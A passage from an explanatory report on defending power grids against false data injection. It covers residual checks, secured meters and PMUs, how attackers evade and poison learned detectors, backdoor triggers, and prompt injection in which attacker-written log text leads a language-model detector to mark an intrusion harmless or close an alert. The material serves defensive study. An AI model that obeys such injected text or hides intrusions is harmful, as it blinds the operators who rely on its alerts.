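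Consistent false data may still be detectable from the estimated state of the grid, which none of the three inputs in the table included. A false state has to be physically possible, but the grid may rarely or never enter it. When Hoque and colleagues trained a random forest on the simulated measurements instead of the residuals, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.97 on consistent false data, although attackers who tailored the data to the detector could defeat it.

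### Comparing estimates with normal operation

Suppose the two plants in the example normally share the town's load in a ratio of 40 to 60. A load of 120 should then produce line flows of 48 and 72. The false flows of 40 and 80 add up to 120, but they do not fit the usual ratio. An anomaly detector can learn many such relationships and flag estimated states that break them.

Hoque and colleagues tested this idea with a full nonlinear state estimator on the 14-bus grid. It used 72 readings to estimate 27 values, the bus voltages and their angles. A voltage angle is the timing of the voltage wave at one bus relative to a reference bus, and differences between angles drive power along the lines. Consistent false data shifted one estimated angle by 4° without triggering the residual checks. On a 100-megawatt scale, an error of that size would change the calculated flow on a line with a reactance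 of 0.2 by about 35 megawatts.

The researchers compared two ways of detecting such a shift. The first, a forecasting test, extends the recent trend of an angle and adds up the differences between forecasts and estimates. It detects a sudden jump almost immediately, but if the attacker changes the angle slowly, the false change becomes part of the trend and the forecasts follow it.

The other test uses principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a set of data, to learn how all the estimated values normally vary together. Six patterns were enough to describe the 27 values. The test then measures how far each new estimate is from the closest combination of those patterns. That distance depends on the size of the false change, however slowly the attacker introduces it.

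The researchers ran 50 attacks at each speed and repeated the experiment on a 118-bus grid. The table gives the share of attacks that each test caught:

| Change in angle per step | Forecasting, 14 buses | Patterns, 14 buses | Forecasting, 118 buses | Patterns, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05° | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.02° | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

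The pattern test caught every attack on the smaller grid, but on the larger one it missed about half of the slowest attacks. A theoretical calculation had predicted that it would catch nearly all of these, but the calculation relied on simplifying assumptions about the estimator and its errors, so the simulated result is more reliable.

The total change in an angle may matter more than how fast it changes. On the 14-bus grid, an estimate becomes suspicious once an angle is wrong by about 0.36°, and the slowest attack had reached about 0.46° by the end of the recording. The researchers have not worked out the corresponding limit for the larger grid. If that limit is higher, the test might still catch the slow attacks, but only after they have further distorted the control room's view of the grid.

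These results are promising for a learned detector, and the false-alarm rates are lower than they look. The researchers aimed for a false alarm in 5% of harmless recordings, each 40 steps long on the larger grid. If the estimator ran once a minute, that would be one false alarm about every 13 hours. The pattern test beat the target, with one alarm in 90 harmless recordings, although such a small number leaves its true rate uncertain.

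An attacker could try to choose a false state that fits the normal patterns. In the example, the attacker would have to falsify all three meters to report flows of 48 and 72 and a load of 120. Hoque and colleagues calculated that when a single value on the 14-bus grid is changed, an average of 88% of the change, measured by its squared size, falls outside the normal patterns. A change to one value is therefore hard to hide, but an attacker who can coordinate changes at many buses has more freedom. The test used artificial demand data, and real seasons and weather could make normal operation more varied.

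### Meters that the attacker cannot reach

Protecting some of the meters limits the false states an attacker can create. In the example, suppose the utility secures the meters on both lines so that nobody can alter their readings. The two flows then determine the load, so if an attacker significantly falsifies the town's meter reading, it will not match. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that protecting a set of basic measurements, meaning just enough readings to determine the whole state, is both necessary and sufficient to detect the attacks that Liu and colleagues described.

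On the 300-bus model, this means protecting about 300 of the 1,122 meters. A utility that protects fewer will still block some attacks and force attackers to compromise more meters for others. *Data Attack Isolation in Power Networks Using Secure Voltage Magnitude Measurements* (Sou, Sandberg and Johansson, 2014) proposes using secured voltage readings to check power-flow readings that may be false. The method also helps identify which readings are bad when there are several, which is difficult with ordinary residual checks.

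A phasor measurement unit (PMU) can provide a particularly useful second reading. It uses a shared time signal to synchronize its voltage and current measurements with those of other units across the grid, so engineers can get voltage angles directly instead of estimating them from power flows. *Synchrophasor Applications for Wide Area* gives a typical rate of 30 to 60 records a second, compared with one every four to six seconds from SCADA. The speed helps with brief disturbances, but the main benefit against false data that agree with the physics is an additional measurement that the attacker may not control.

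*Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks on Power System State* (2013) explains that a secured PMU at a bus prevents an attacker from falsifying the estimated state there. At the time, grids had too few PMUs to determine their whole state without SCADA readings. *Smart Grid Integrity Attacks* (2011) shows that engineers can neutralise a given set of attacks with one more secured PMU than there are attacks, if they choose the buses carefully. Finding the smallest sufficient number is a hard computational problem on large grids.

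Many PMUs take their time from GPS satellites, so their measurements can't be trusted automatically. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Smart Grids to GPS Spoofing*, Risbud, Gatsis and Taha (2018) find that false GPS signals can notably alter PMU measurements and mislead operators. They propose a method for identifying the most vulnerable units, which could help a utility decide which to secure first.

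The sensors also need a separate route to the control room. Peisert, Roberts and Scaglione (2018) checked SCADA reports against independent PMU measurements on a local distribution grid. In one scenario, an intruder tests their control by connecting a spare transformer alongside the main one, then sends false SCADA messages to hide the change. Customers notice nothing, but two similar transformers connected side by side have about half the impedance of one, which changes how the voltage responds to current. In a simulation, measurements from a PMU on the line leaving the substation revealed the drop in impedance, contradicting the SCADA report.

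The same project also simulated an attacker who could falsify data from the independent sensors. The researchers simulated a short circuit on a line with three PMUs and replaced some of the PMU data with recordings from before the fault. Falsifying one sensor's data barely affected the central detector, but falsifying another's greatly reduced the number of changes it found. When both were falsified, it found none. Software at the more important sensor would still have flagged the fault because it read the measurements before the attacker altered them, so Peisert and colleagues suggest storing data on site for later investigation.

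Even a genuine mismatch may not be the work of an intruder. After detecting the transformer change, the system would notify the control centre, where staff would have to find out whether someone had planned the switching. They could phone the site and ask a technician to check the switch. The technician could also check a measurement by reading an instrument, provided that it doesn't get its reading from the compromised meter. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* includes independent verification of selected values among its defences, and a phone call is a simple way to do this.

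A call is too slow for continuous monitoring, and if the substation is unstaffed, a crew has to drive there first. Operators also need a reason to call. Liu and colleagues note that experienced operators may notice that something is wrong, but a gradual false change could look like an ordinary rise in demand. The pattern test could show them which estimates are most worth checking, and the technician could then provide a reading that did not pass through the compromised network.

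## Evasion: attacks shaped to look harmless

The third premise of the argument for AI is that learned detectors keep working when attackers target them. An attacker can target a detector already in use through evasion, which means shaping an attack so that the detector classifies it as harmless. Evasion does not require access to the detector's software or training data.

### Why a small change can be enough

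Suppose a detector reads two values, *a* and *b*, calculates the score 2*a* + 3*b*, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds 10. An attack that produces *a* = 3 and *b* = 2 scores 12. If the attacker lowers both values by 0.5, the score drops to 9.5 and the detector raises no alarm.

Most real detectors are more complex than a simple sum, but they all have a boundary between alarm and no alarm. Training sets this boundary to separate the recorded attacks from the recorded harmless cases. Many slightly different attacks were never recorded, and some of them fall on the harmless side.

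The more inputs an attacker can change, the less each one has to change. If a detector added up 100 inputs, lowering each by 0.03 would lower the score by 3. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reports a similar pattern in about 2,200 tests of neural networks that detect attacks in general network traffic. Evasion succeeded more often as the number of inputs rose from 30 to 123, and as layers were added to the network. But cutting the inputs to 12 made some networks easier to evade again.

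This complicates the case for combining data sources, which let a detector on the simulated 14-bus grid catch more kinds of attack. Each added input can reveal an attack, but the attacker can also adjust it unless it comes from a meter they cannot reach.

### What an attacker may know

elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, sort attackers by their knowledge of the detector. An attacker who knows everything has the formula itself, and in the example would lower *b* first because it has the larger weight. One who sees only the outputs can try different changes and watch which of them set off the alarm. One who knows nothing has to guess, or train a substitute on similar data and hope that whatever gets past the substitute also gets past the original. Many attackers would have partial knowledge.

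Outsiders normally cannot see the outputs of a detector inside a company's network, so elShehaby and Matrawy doubt that attacks that need those outputs are practical. They consider guessing and substitutes more realistic, although guessing gives inconsistent results. Zografopoulos and colleagues are more worried about power grids, where monitoring runs continuously for years and gives a patient attacker time to observe how a detector behaves.

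Whether an attacker can see the detector's alerts depends on how far they have got into the company's systems. Someone outside the company sees none. The intruders who took over operators' workstations in Ukraine in 2015 could have seen any alerts that appeared on those screens.

An attacker also has to produce the desired change through real messages or readings. In many experiments, researchers edit the detector's inputs directly, for example by lowering the average packet length. An intruder would have to send different packets, which may also change other inputs, and the attack would still have to work.

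### The worst cases

Hoque and colleagues tested their random forest on the paired recordings of network traffic and electrical measurements, directly editing each input by no more than a tenth of its standard deviation. Without evasion, the forest's macro-F1 was 0.96. The last column shows results for a forest also trained on evasive examples, a defence called adversarial training.

| How the attacker chose the changes | Macro-F1 | With adversarial training |
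|---|---|---|
| Random tries | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| With a substitute model | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| By testing them on the forest itself | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| The same, with changes to network data too | 0.34 | 0.55 |

These figures are limits on the possible damage, and Hoque and colleagues do not present them as the results of realistic attacks. The test did not require the altered inputs to match a possible state of the grid. Macro-F1 also drops when the forest mistakes one type of attack for another, even though a utility would still get an alert.

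The differences between the rows matter more. An attacker with a substitute model did no better than one making random tries, but access to the forest's outputs made the attack far more effective. A developer who tested only the substitute-model and random attacks would therefore think the forest much more robust than it is.

### How far physics limits the attacker

Suppose that physics fixes *a* + *b* = 5, as it would if two lines supplied a load of 5 megawatts. The attacker can no longer lower both values. If they lower *b* by 0.5, they have to raise *a* by 0.5, and the score only falls from 12 to 11.5. To avoid the alarm, they must move each value by 2, to *a* = 5 and *b* = 0. Without the physical law, lowering each by 0.4 would have been enough.

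Zografopoulos and colleagues describe the same effect in power grids. An evasion method borrowed from image recognition rarely fools a detector of false grid data, although it fools image classifiers with changes that people can barely see. In grid data, the changes make the readings inconsistent with one another, so the ordinary residual check in state estimation flags them before the changes are large enough to fool the learned detector.

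But researchers have since designed attacks that pass both checks. Hoque and colleagues tested one on the simulated 14-bus grid. They trained a random forest on 1,200 harmless and 1,200 falsified states, then let the attacker search for false states that the forest would class as harmless. A model of the grid converted each state into a complete set of consistent readings, so the residual did not change. The forest's macro-F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33, which is also what a detector that never raised an alarm would score on equal numbers of harmless and falsified cases.

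In a version that was harder for the attacker, some lines had no meters, and the attacker had to keep a chosen false value in place while adjusting the others. The forest's recall on false data fell to 0.26. Adding physically possible evasions to its training data raised recall to 0.53, so the forest still missed almost half of the attacks. This also lowered its macro-F1 without evasion from 0.89 to 0.84.

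This attacker had two advantages that a real one might lack. The search used the forest's estimate of how likely each state was to be an attack, which an outsider would not see. The attack was also tested only against the linear model of the grid, and a nonlinear estimator might have flagged its readings.

The results cannot show how much physical limits protect against evasion, because the tests with and without those limits used different data and detectors. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which studies false sensor data in another field, reviews evasion research and finds that nobody has measured how much a conservation law reduces an attacker's options.

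The number of quantities an attacker can vary independently gives a rough idea of how much freedom physics leaves. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) uses a linear model of the 14-bus grid in which a detector reads 54 measurements, but 13 voltage angles determine all of them. An attacker whose false readings obey physics can therefore vary 13 quantities independently instead of 54. On the 118-bus grid, the attacker can vary 117 instead of 490. Physics removes about three-quarters of the attacker's freedom in both cases, but leaves far more than in the example with two values, where only one direction was left.

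*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites work in which attackers who controlled only some of a plant's variables could still mislead detectors that read sequences of measurements. The paper concludes that a good score on clean data is no evidence of robustness.

### The trade-off between effect and stealth

An attacker may weaken an attack by changing it to evade the detector. In the example, silencing the alarm meant reducing *b* to 0. If the attack depended on reporting *b* as 2, it would no longer achieve its purpose.

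Researchers measure this loss as the change of attack intensity, which is the size of the falsification after it is altered to evade detection divided by its original size. If an attacker wanted to add 20 megawatts to a reading but could add only 12 without being detected, the ratio would be 0.6. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that attacks that evade detection more often generally have a lower ratio.

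In simulations by Chen and colleagues, larger falsifications lost more of their intensity and were easier to detect. Evasion therefore works better for small falsifications, which limits the harm, but a small error can still matter on a line close to its limit. If a line with a limit of 60 megawatts carries 62, an attacker needs to hide only slightly more than 2 megawatts.

### Defences and what they cost

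**Adversarial training** helped in every test by Hoque and colleagues, but it mainly protects against attacks similar to those in the training data. Chen and colleagues tested it against an attacker who kept adapting to the current version of the detector. Adversarial training and two other defences that leave the detector fixed after training caught none of the evasive attacks on grids of 14, 30 and 118 buses. One form of adversarial training also reduced accuracy on ordinary data to 0.90 on the 14-bus grid.

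**Randomized smoothing** adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. An attacker's small change is then less likely to decide the result. Smoothing raised the forest's macro-F1 from 0.67 to 0.80 against the attacker who tested changes on the forest itself, but the smoothed forest flagged 9.1% of harmless windows. Each window lasts half a second, so a detector running continuously at that rate would raise a false alarm every five or six seconds.

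Hoque and colleagues attribute this rate to the smoothing. But their ordinary forest also misclassified about 9% of harmless windows in one test, so the smoothing may have added little to it. Both versions would have to raise far fewer false alarms before a control room could use them.

**Input padding** adds extra values to the measurements before the detector reads them, so that an attack designed for the original inputs no longer fits. *Pseudo-Feature Padding* (Riya and colleagues, 2026) drew these values at random from the typical range of less important measurements. On four simulated grids, the padded detector caught 92% to 96% of evasive attacks, compared with 30% to 40% for an undefended detector and 59% to 64% for one with adversarial training. Training took 35 seconds instead of 10, and each decision took only 0.1 milliseconds longer.

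In the test, the attacker knew the model and its training data but not the padding. Riya and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the padding for later work. Padding with zeros did about as well (93% to 95%) as padding with random values, so randomness had no clear benefit in this test. Random values are supposed to help because an attacker cannot predict them, but one who knew the method could look for a change that works with most random values.

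**Ensembles** combine several detectors with different boundaries, because a change that gets past one may not get past the rest. Chen and colleagues trained ten neural networks, let them vote, and proposed replacing them regularly. They also changed the grid itself. Some lines have devices that adjust their reactance, the property that determines how much power flows for a given difference in voltage angle. Changing it makes the attacker's model of the grid out of date, so false readings that used to be consistent no longer are. The table shows results for the 14-bus grid:

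| Defence | Recall on evasive attacks | Preparation time | Increase in generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks, six with adversarial training | 0.94 | 64 minutes | None |
| Small line changes and the residual check | 0.09 | None | Not given |
| Large line changes and the residual check | Over 0.99 | None | 1.6% |
| Small line changes and ten networks, one with adversarial training | Over 0.99 | 26 minutes | 0.1% |

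For a grid that spends $1 million a day on generation, the last option would cost about $1,000 a day, and the large line changes would cost about $16,000. The combination kept its accuracy above 99% on harmless data and ordinary false data. But if the estimator ran once a minute, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean 14 false alarms a day.

The comparison with fixed defences is less clear than it looks, because Chen and colleagues gave the attacker up-to-date knowledge of the fixed defences but only outdated knowledge of the changing ones. This fits the method, which is meant to change the defences faster than an outsider can learn about them. But an intruder who can read the current models and line settings from a control-centre computer would have up-to-date knowledge of the changing defences as well. Zografopoulos and colleagues also recommend defences that change, but their report is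 not independent support because Chen and Lakshminarayana contributed to it.

**Simpler detectors** may be the cheapest defence. In tests by elShehaby and Matrawy, a shallow network with fewer inputs resisted evasion better than deeper networks with adversarial training. A network with one hidden layer and 30 inputs still had an F1 score of 0.995 on unaltered traffic. The data came from office-type networks, where most attacks are easier to recognise than a false meter reading. A utility would therefore have to check that a small model is accurate enough on the utility's own data.

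**Physics checks** force an attacker to keep the readings consistent, and utilities already have one in state estimation. The check becomes much stronger when the attacker cannot alter some of the readings. In the example, if a secured meter shows that *a* is 3, the law *a* + *b* = 5 means that *b* must be 2, so the attacker cannot change the score from 12. The utility must secure enough meters for this to work.

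elShehaby and Matrawy found that continuous retraining can also make evasion less effective, even when the training data contains no evasive examples, because the detector's decision boundary keeps moving. But each retraining gives an attacker another chance to corrupt the training data.

### Whether real attackers do this

No publicly documented attack on a power grid is known to have used evasion against a learned detector. Drawing on evidence from other industries, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics against systems based on machine learning. A gradient shows how strongly each input affects the score, so in the example it consists of the weights 2 and 3. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients for a real attack.

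*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines published cases of supposedly real attacks on machine learning. In some, academics attacked a working system without malicious intent, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, ordinary security measures could have largely prevented the attack.

Attackers have easier ways into a grid, such as stolen passwords. The forest model that Hoque and colleagues ran on real grid traffic also missed most falsified values even when they weren't designed to evade it. A utility with this detector would gain more from reading the message contents, or from requiring a second proof of identity at login, than from adversarial training.

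The lack of known cases is weaker evidence about the future. Few utilities used learned detectors during the best-known grid attacks, so intruders rarely had one to evade. A successful evasion also raises no alert, and investigators might never discover that a detector missed the attack. Evasion becomes more worthwhile if utilities close the easier routes of attack and rely more on learned detectors.

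Customers who steal electricity already have a motive to evade detection, and they may have the meter at home. Critchley (2024), in *Machine Learning*, describes a detector from the State University of New York that identifies customers who falsify their consumption readings. It checks for anomalies in both the readings and explanations of the model's decisions, and it withstood several standard evasion methods. False consumption data can also mislead the people who manage a distribution grid, although one household's readings would make little difference.

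Intruders can also evade a detector without any mathematics. The Kyiv intruders used real passwords and existing tools, which would make their activity look more normal to many anomaly detectors. An attacker could make the slow changes in voltage angle that escaped the forecasting test on the 14-bus grid without knowing the detector's formula. These simple tactics are a more immediate concern than the mathematical searches in most evasion research, and detector tests should include them.

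Automating the response could make evasion easier. When alerts go only to analysts, an intruder does not find out which actions raised one. If software cuts off connections as soon as it flags them, the intruder sees the detector's decision and can try something different through another account. An attacker with that kind of access brought the forest's macro-F1 down to 0.67, compared with 0.80 for an attacker using a substitute. A utility could delay its responses to hide the decision, but it would lose some of the speed that makes automation attractive.

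## Poisoning, and attacks on the detector's own software

An attacker who cannot disguise an attack may be able to change the detector instead, by corrupting its training data or breaking into its software. Premise 3 therefore also depends on how a utility and its vendor train, update and protect the detector.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, defines poisoning as an attack during a model's training. Availability poisoning makes the model worse in general, while targeted poisoning changes its decisions on a few chosen cases. Backdoor poisoning makes the model misjudge any input that contains a hidden trigger pattern. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, so signatures can also be poisoned if software writes them automatically.

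### Wrong labels

If an attacker relabels attack records as harmless, a supervised detector trained on them learns to treat similar attacks as harmless. Labels can also be wrong without tampering. In a test by Moosmann and colleagues, security centre employees misjudged 17% of alarms, and a detector trained on such decisions would learn their mistakes.

*FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested this on a small classifier of general network traffic. Relabelling 5% or 10% of the 1,134 attack records in the training data had no measurable effect, and the classifier still caught every attack. At 15%, it missed 38.7% of attacks but raised fewer false alarms, so a utility that judged it by false alarms might mistake the damage for an improvement. The classifier was an experimental quantum model trained on only 1,600 records, so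 the 15% figure is weak evidence of where a grid detector would fail.

### A baseline recorded with an intruder inside

An anomaly detector learns its baseline from a recording of normal operation, which needs to be free of attacks. But intruders may stay on a network for weeks, as in Kyiv, or for months, as at a Polish plant. If the recording is made during that time, the detector could treat the intruders' connections as normal. Seven hours of intruder activity would make up about 1% of a 30-day recording.

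*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* measured the effect of such contamination on 11 detectors, using data from a water-treatment testbed. The researchers added attack records equal to 1% to 10% of the normal training data, or added noise to some of the normal records. They then tested the detectors on data they had not tampered with:

| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Lowest F1 with contaminated data |
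|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Adding 1% was enough to lower the LSTM autoencoder to 0.44 and the nearest-neighbour detector to about 0.34. The nearest-neighbour detector compares each new record with the most similar ones in its training data, so a few attack records there make later attacks look normal. Principal component analysis and the isolation forest summarise the data more broadly, so a few bad records affect them less.

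The experiment may exaggerate the harm to some detectors. The researchers split most of the data at random, so an attack record added to the training data could have been recorded seconds before one in the test data. This is a fair test for an intruder who keeps doing the same thing, but the poisoning would probably be less help to a later attack of a different kind. On the other hand, the researchers set the alert thresholds with clean, correctly labelled data, which a utility with an undiscovered intruder would not have.

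A utility that is unsure whether its network is clean therefore has a reason to choose a detector with a lower score on clean data. It also has a reason to keep fixed rules. If engineers write the list of permitted connections from the substation's design instead of recorded traffic, the list will not include the intruder's connections.

### Moving the detector's idea of normal

Retraining lets an attacker change a detector that began with a clean baseline. Suppose a detector watches the flow on a line and keeps a running average *m*, which starts at 100 megawatts. It raises an alert if a reading *x* differs from the average by more than 10. If it raises no alert, it treats the reading as normal and updates the average:

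$$m_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,m + 0.1\,x$$

A false reading of 150 megawatts would raise an alert immediately, but one of 110 passes and moves the average to 101, so a reading of 111 passes next. Each update can move the average by at most 1 megawatt, but after 40 such updates it reaches 140, and a reading of 150 no longer raises an alert.

After 11 updates the average is 111, so a true reading of 100 would raise an alert and the attacker has to keep falsifying the meter. If the detector updates once a day, the attack lasts 40 days, and the false readings have to agree with the other meters throughout. Halving the tolerance to 5 megawatts would extend the attack to 90 days but would also cause more false alarms.

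A utility cannot simply stop retraining its detector, because normal behaviour changes over time. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, cite a study of two recordings made at different times on the same testbed. The testbed had changed so much between them that a detector trained on the older recording could be useless on the newer one.

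Learning only from readings that raised no alert does not resolve the dilemma. If a new solar farm permanently changes the flow from 100 to 130 megawatts, the detector in the example flags every reading and never adapts unless someone confirms that the change is legitimate. It still accepts false readings that change gradually.

Kravchik and colleagues tested gradual poisoning on an autoencoder that retrains on recent data, excluding any that raised an alert. Their attacker controls one sensor in a water-treatment plant and knows everything about the detector. The attacker wants to hide one of seven attacks that falsify a water-level reading, which could make a tank overflow or run dry. To do this, the attacker feeds in false signals that move step by step from normal towards the planned attack.

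When the autoencoder examined two readings at a time, this method hid all seven attacks after 1 to 11 batches of false data. With 30 readings at a time, it hid six of them and needed 5 to 39 batches. Examining longer sequences lowered the F1 score only slightly, from about 0.85 for single readings to 0.83. A lower alert threshold also made poisoning harder, and on this dataset the researchers could cut the threshold to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms.

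Running two autoencoders together worked better still in a test on artificial signals. One attack needed 8 batches to get past a detector that used short sequences and 5 to get past one that used long sequences. It needed 62 to get past both together, because the false data had to suit both models at once.

These results are less alarming than the success rate suggests. Many attacks on the artificial signals needed several times as much false data as the detector's original training set contained. Kravchik and colleagues point out that a human operator is more likely to notice a long attack, and natural changes in the process can undo its effect. They also used recorded data, whereas in a working plant the controllers would react to the false readings and change the other measurements. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), which tested the same kind of detector, concluded that such detectors resist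 poisoning better than models that classify malware or images.

### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger can be harder to discover than a shifted baseline because the detector works normally until the trigger appears. Suppose ten attack records in a training set of one million are labeled "harmless" and share the same unusual gap between messages. The detector may learn that this gap means "harmless". Ordinary test data does not contain the gap, so the detector's test score does not change.

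Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted triggers in a neural network that classifies connections on general computer networks. Altering as little as 0.001% of the training data was enough, and the classifier's scores on clean data barely changed. Features based on timing made the most effective triggers.

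That percentage could mislead a utility with a small dataset. In a million records, 0.001% is ten, but in 10,000 it is less than one. An attacker would have to alter a larger share of the smaller set, although perhaps still only a few records.

Experiments with power-grid models poisoned larger shares of the training data. *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022) poisoned a model that works out which of 86 locations has a fault. With 2% to 10% of the training data poisoned, a change to a single input made the model report location 1 in most test cases, but it remained accurate on clean data. A utility relying on it could send a repair crew to the wrong place. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, also report a successful attack with 10% of the data poisoned. Both studies concern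 fault finding, not intrusion detection, but intrusion detectors have the same weakness in their training process.

To find a trigger, Spelter and colleagues change one feature at a time and look for the smallest change that makes the detector accept most attacks. Clean detectors are also sensitive to some features, so this search is not enough by itself. In one test, it ranked the poisoned feature only 21st. The researchers then ran the same search on a reference model trained on a small set of trusted data, and looked for the features where the two models differed most. This comparison ranked the poisoned feature first in that test and second in another, so the method gives investigators a short list rather than a definite answer.

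They can then remove the suspicious records and retrain, or disable the parts of the network that respond to the trigger. But the search requires trusted data, and a trigger spread over several features is harder to find. The NIST taxonomy notes that most defences against hidden triggers are designed for image classifiers. It also cites work showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural pattern in the data.

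### Who can reach the training data

Poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases in the NIST taxonomy involve services that learned from data anyone could submit. Spammers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, to make it misclassify that ransomware.

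A utility's detector learns from data on the utility's own network, so an outsider who wants to poison that data has to break into the network or falsify a sensor's readings first. An intruder with that access might prefer to open breakers, as the attackers did in Ukraine in 2015. Poisoning makes more sense for an intruder who wants a later attack to go unnoticed.

An attacker can also corrupt a model at the vendor. If the vendor trains one model for many customers, this compromises the detector at all of them without the attacker entering any of their networks. The NIST taxonomy describes an attack that manipulates the random numbers used in training so that the finished model detects chosen types of attack less often. Inspecting the training data would not reveal this, because the data are unchanged. The taxonomy calls the design of models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical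 open problem".

### The detector as software with wide access

An attacker can also take over the detector's software without tampering with its training. A detector may receive copies of control traffic from many substations and store readings, equipment lists and network diagrams. CISA and its partner agencies warn that collecting operational data in one place helps attackers plan attacks with more targeted physical effects. The detector's records may contain much of the grid layout that an attacker needs to falsify readings consistently. A model trained on measurements can also retain information about them after the utility has deleted the originals.

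Updates and cloud services give the vendor continuing access. A digital signature shows that an update came from the vendor, but not that the vendor's systems were uncompromised when the update was built. The agencies note that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. They advise utilities to require a list of the software's components, to ask whether the product can run on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and to keep the ability to turn off AI features. The vendors Darktrace and Nozomi Networks contributed to this guidance.

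An intruder with an administrator's password may not need poisoning. They could raise the alert threshold, add an exception for their own computer, or delete alerts before an analyst sees them. The Kyiv intruders did something similar when they switched off a server's event log. A new exception may be hard to spot among the old ones that *The Exclusion Ratchet* describes. If the intruder stops the detector completely, the screen shows no alerts, as it would on a quiet day.

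### Text in logs that a language model reads

Language models add a risk called prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in the data it is analysing. The model receives its own instructions and the data as one sequence of text, and there is no reliable way to prevent this. Logs contain text that outsiders can write, such as the username in a failed login, a file name or the subject of an email. If an attacker writes there that the activity is an approved test, the model may class an intrusion as harmless. A random forest whose only input is the number of failed logins would not be affected.

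In their 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners list prompt injection among AI-specific security risks but do not estimate how likely it is to succeed. The risk depends partly on what the model reads. In their 2026 test, Kong and colleagues gave GPT-4o short message descriptions, which left an attacker little room to insert sentences. A model that reads raw logins, emails and file names is more exposed. In the two-model system from *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, a fixed format for the risk indicators could keep injected sentences from reaching the second model. However, an attacker could still mislead the first model into reporting a low risk.

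Filtering out suspicious phrases is a weak defence because the same meaning can take many forms. In a related trick described in the NIST taxonomy, chatbots that refused requests containing a forbidden word answered when users drew the word with text characters. It is safer to give the model only numbers and fixed codes where possible, and to limit what its answer can do. An analyst still sees an alert from another detector if the model only adds a comment to it. But if the model can close cases, as D3 Security's product does, a successful injection may remove the alert before anyone looks at it.

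### Defences and what they leave open

Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from and who has changed it since. They make it harder to alter stored data or labels unnoticed and help investigators trace a poisoned model back to the bad records. But they cannot show that a meter's readings were accurate or that the network was free of intruders when the data was recorded.

Software can also search for bad records before training. One method in the NIST taxonomy trains several models on different parts of the data and has them vote on which records are suspicious. This works best if the attack appears in only a few parts, so an intruder who was present throughout the recording could corrupt most of the models. Another method leaves out any record that lowers the model's accuracy, but records that plant a hidden trigger may not lower it.

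A utility can detect slow changes by comparing its current model with a reference copy that it doesn't retrain. In the running-average example, it could keep the original average of 100 and call an engineer if the current average differs by more than 15. This check would catch the attacker after 16 updates, whereas without it the attack would succeed after 40. Ordinary growth in demand would also trigger the check, so someone would have to replace the reference from time to time with one built from data they trust.

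In reviewed retraining, a person approves the new data and tests the new model before it goes into use. The tests can include a fixed set of recorded attacks, which should expose a general loss of recall but not a hidden trigger. A utility that retrains separate detectors at 50 substations every month would need 600 reviews a year, or 300 hours of work at half an hour each. Reviewers also need to know about new solar farms, replaced equipment and planned maintenance, which control-room staff and engineers know about but the model's training data may not include.

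The detector needs monitoring too. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs and giving it its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from a person's. A utility can send those logs to a machine that the detector's administrators cannot alter. It can also generate a harmless test event every hour and check from a separate system that an alert arrives. This test would reveal that an intruder or a faulty update had stopped the detector, but it would miss an exception that makes the detector ignore only the intruder's computer, so someone also has to review changes to the settings.

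A one-way data link carries traffic from the control network to the detector but lets nothing back in. The agencies prefer this kind of arrangement because the detector gives an intruder no path to the substations. False readings can still pass through the link and poison the training data, and an intruder can still steal grid data from the detector's side. The link also prevents the detector from blocking an account or isolating a substation. A utility that wants the software to respond by itself has to give it a path back into the control network, which an intruder who takes over the detector could also use.

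## What software and people each caught in the Polish attacks of December 2025

The fourth premise of the argument for AI is that software can also diagnose the cause of an alert, decide on a response and act. Detection scores are weak evidence of this, but a well-documented attack shows who or what did each job. On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* attributes the attack on the country's grid to Russia's security service, the FSB.

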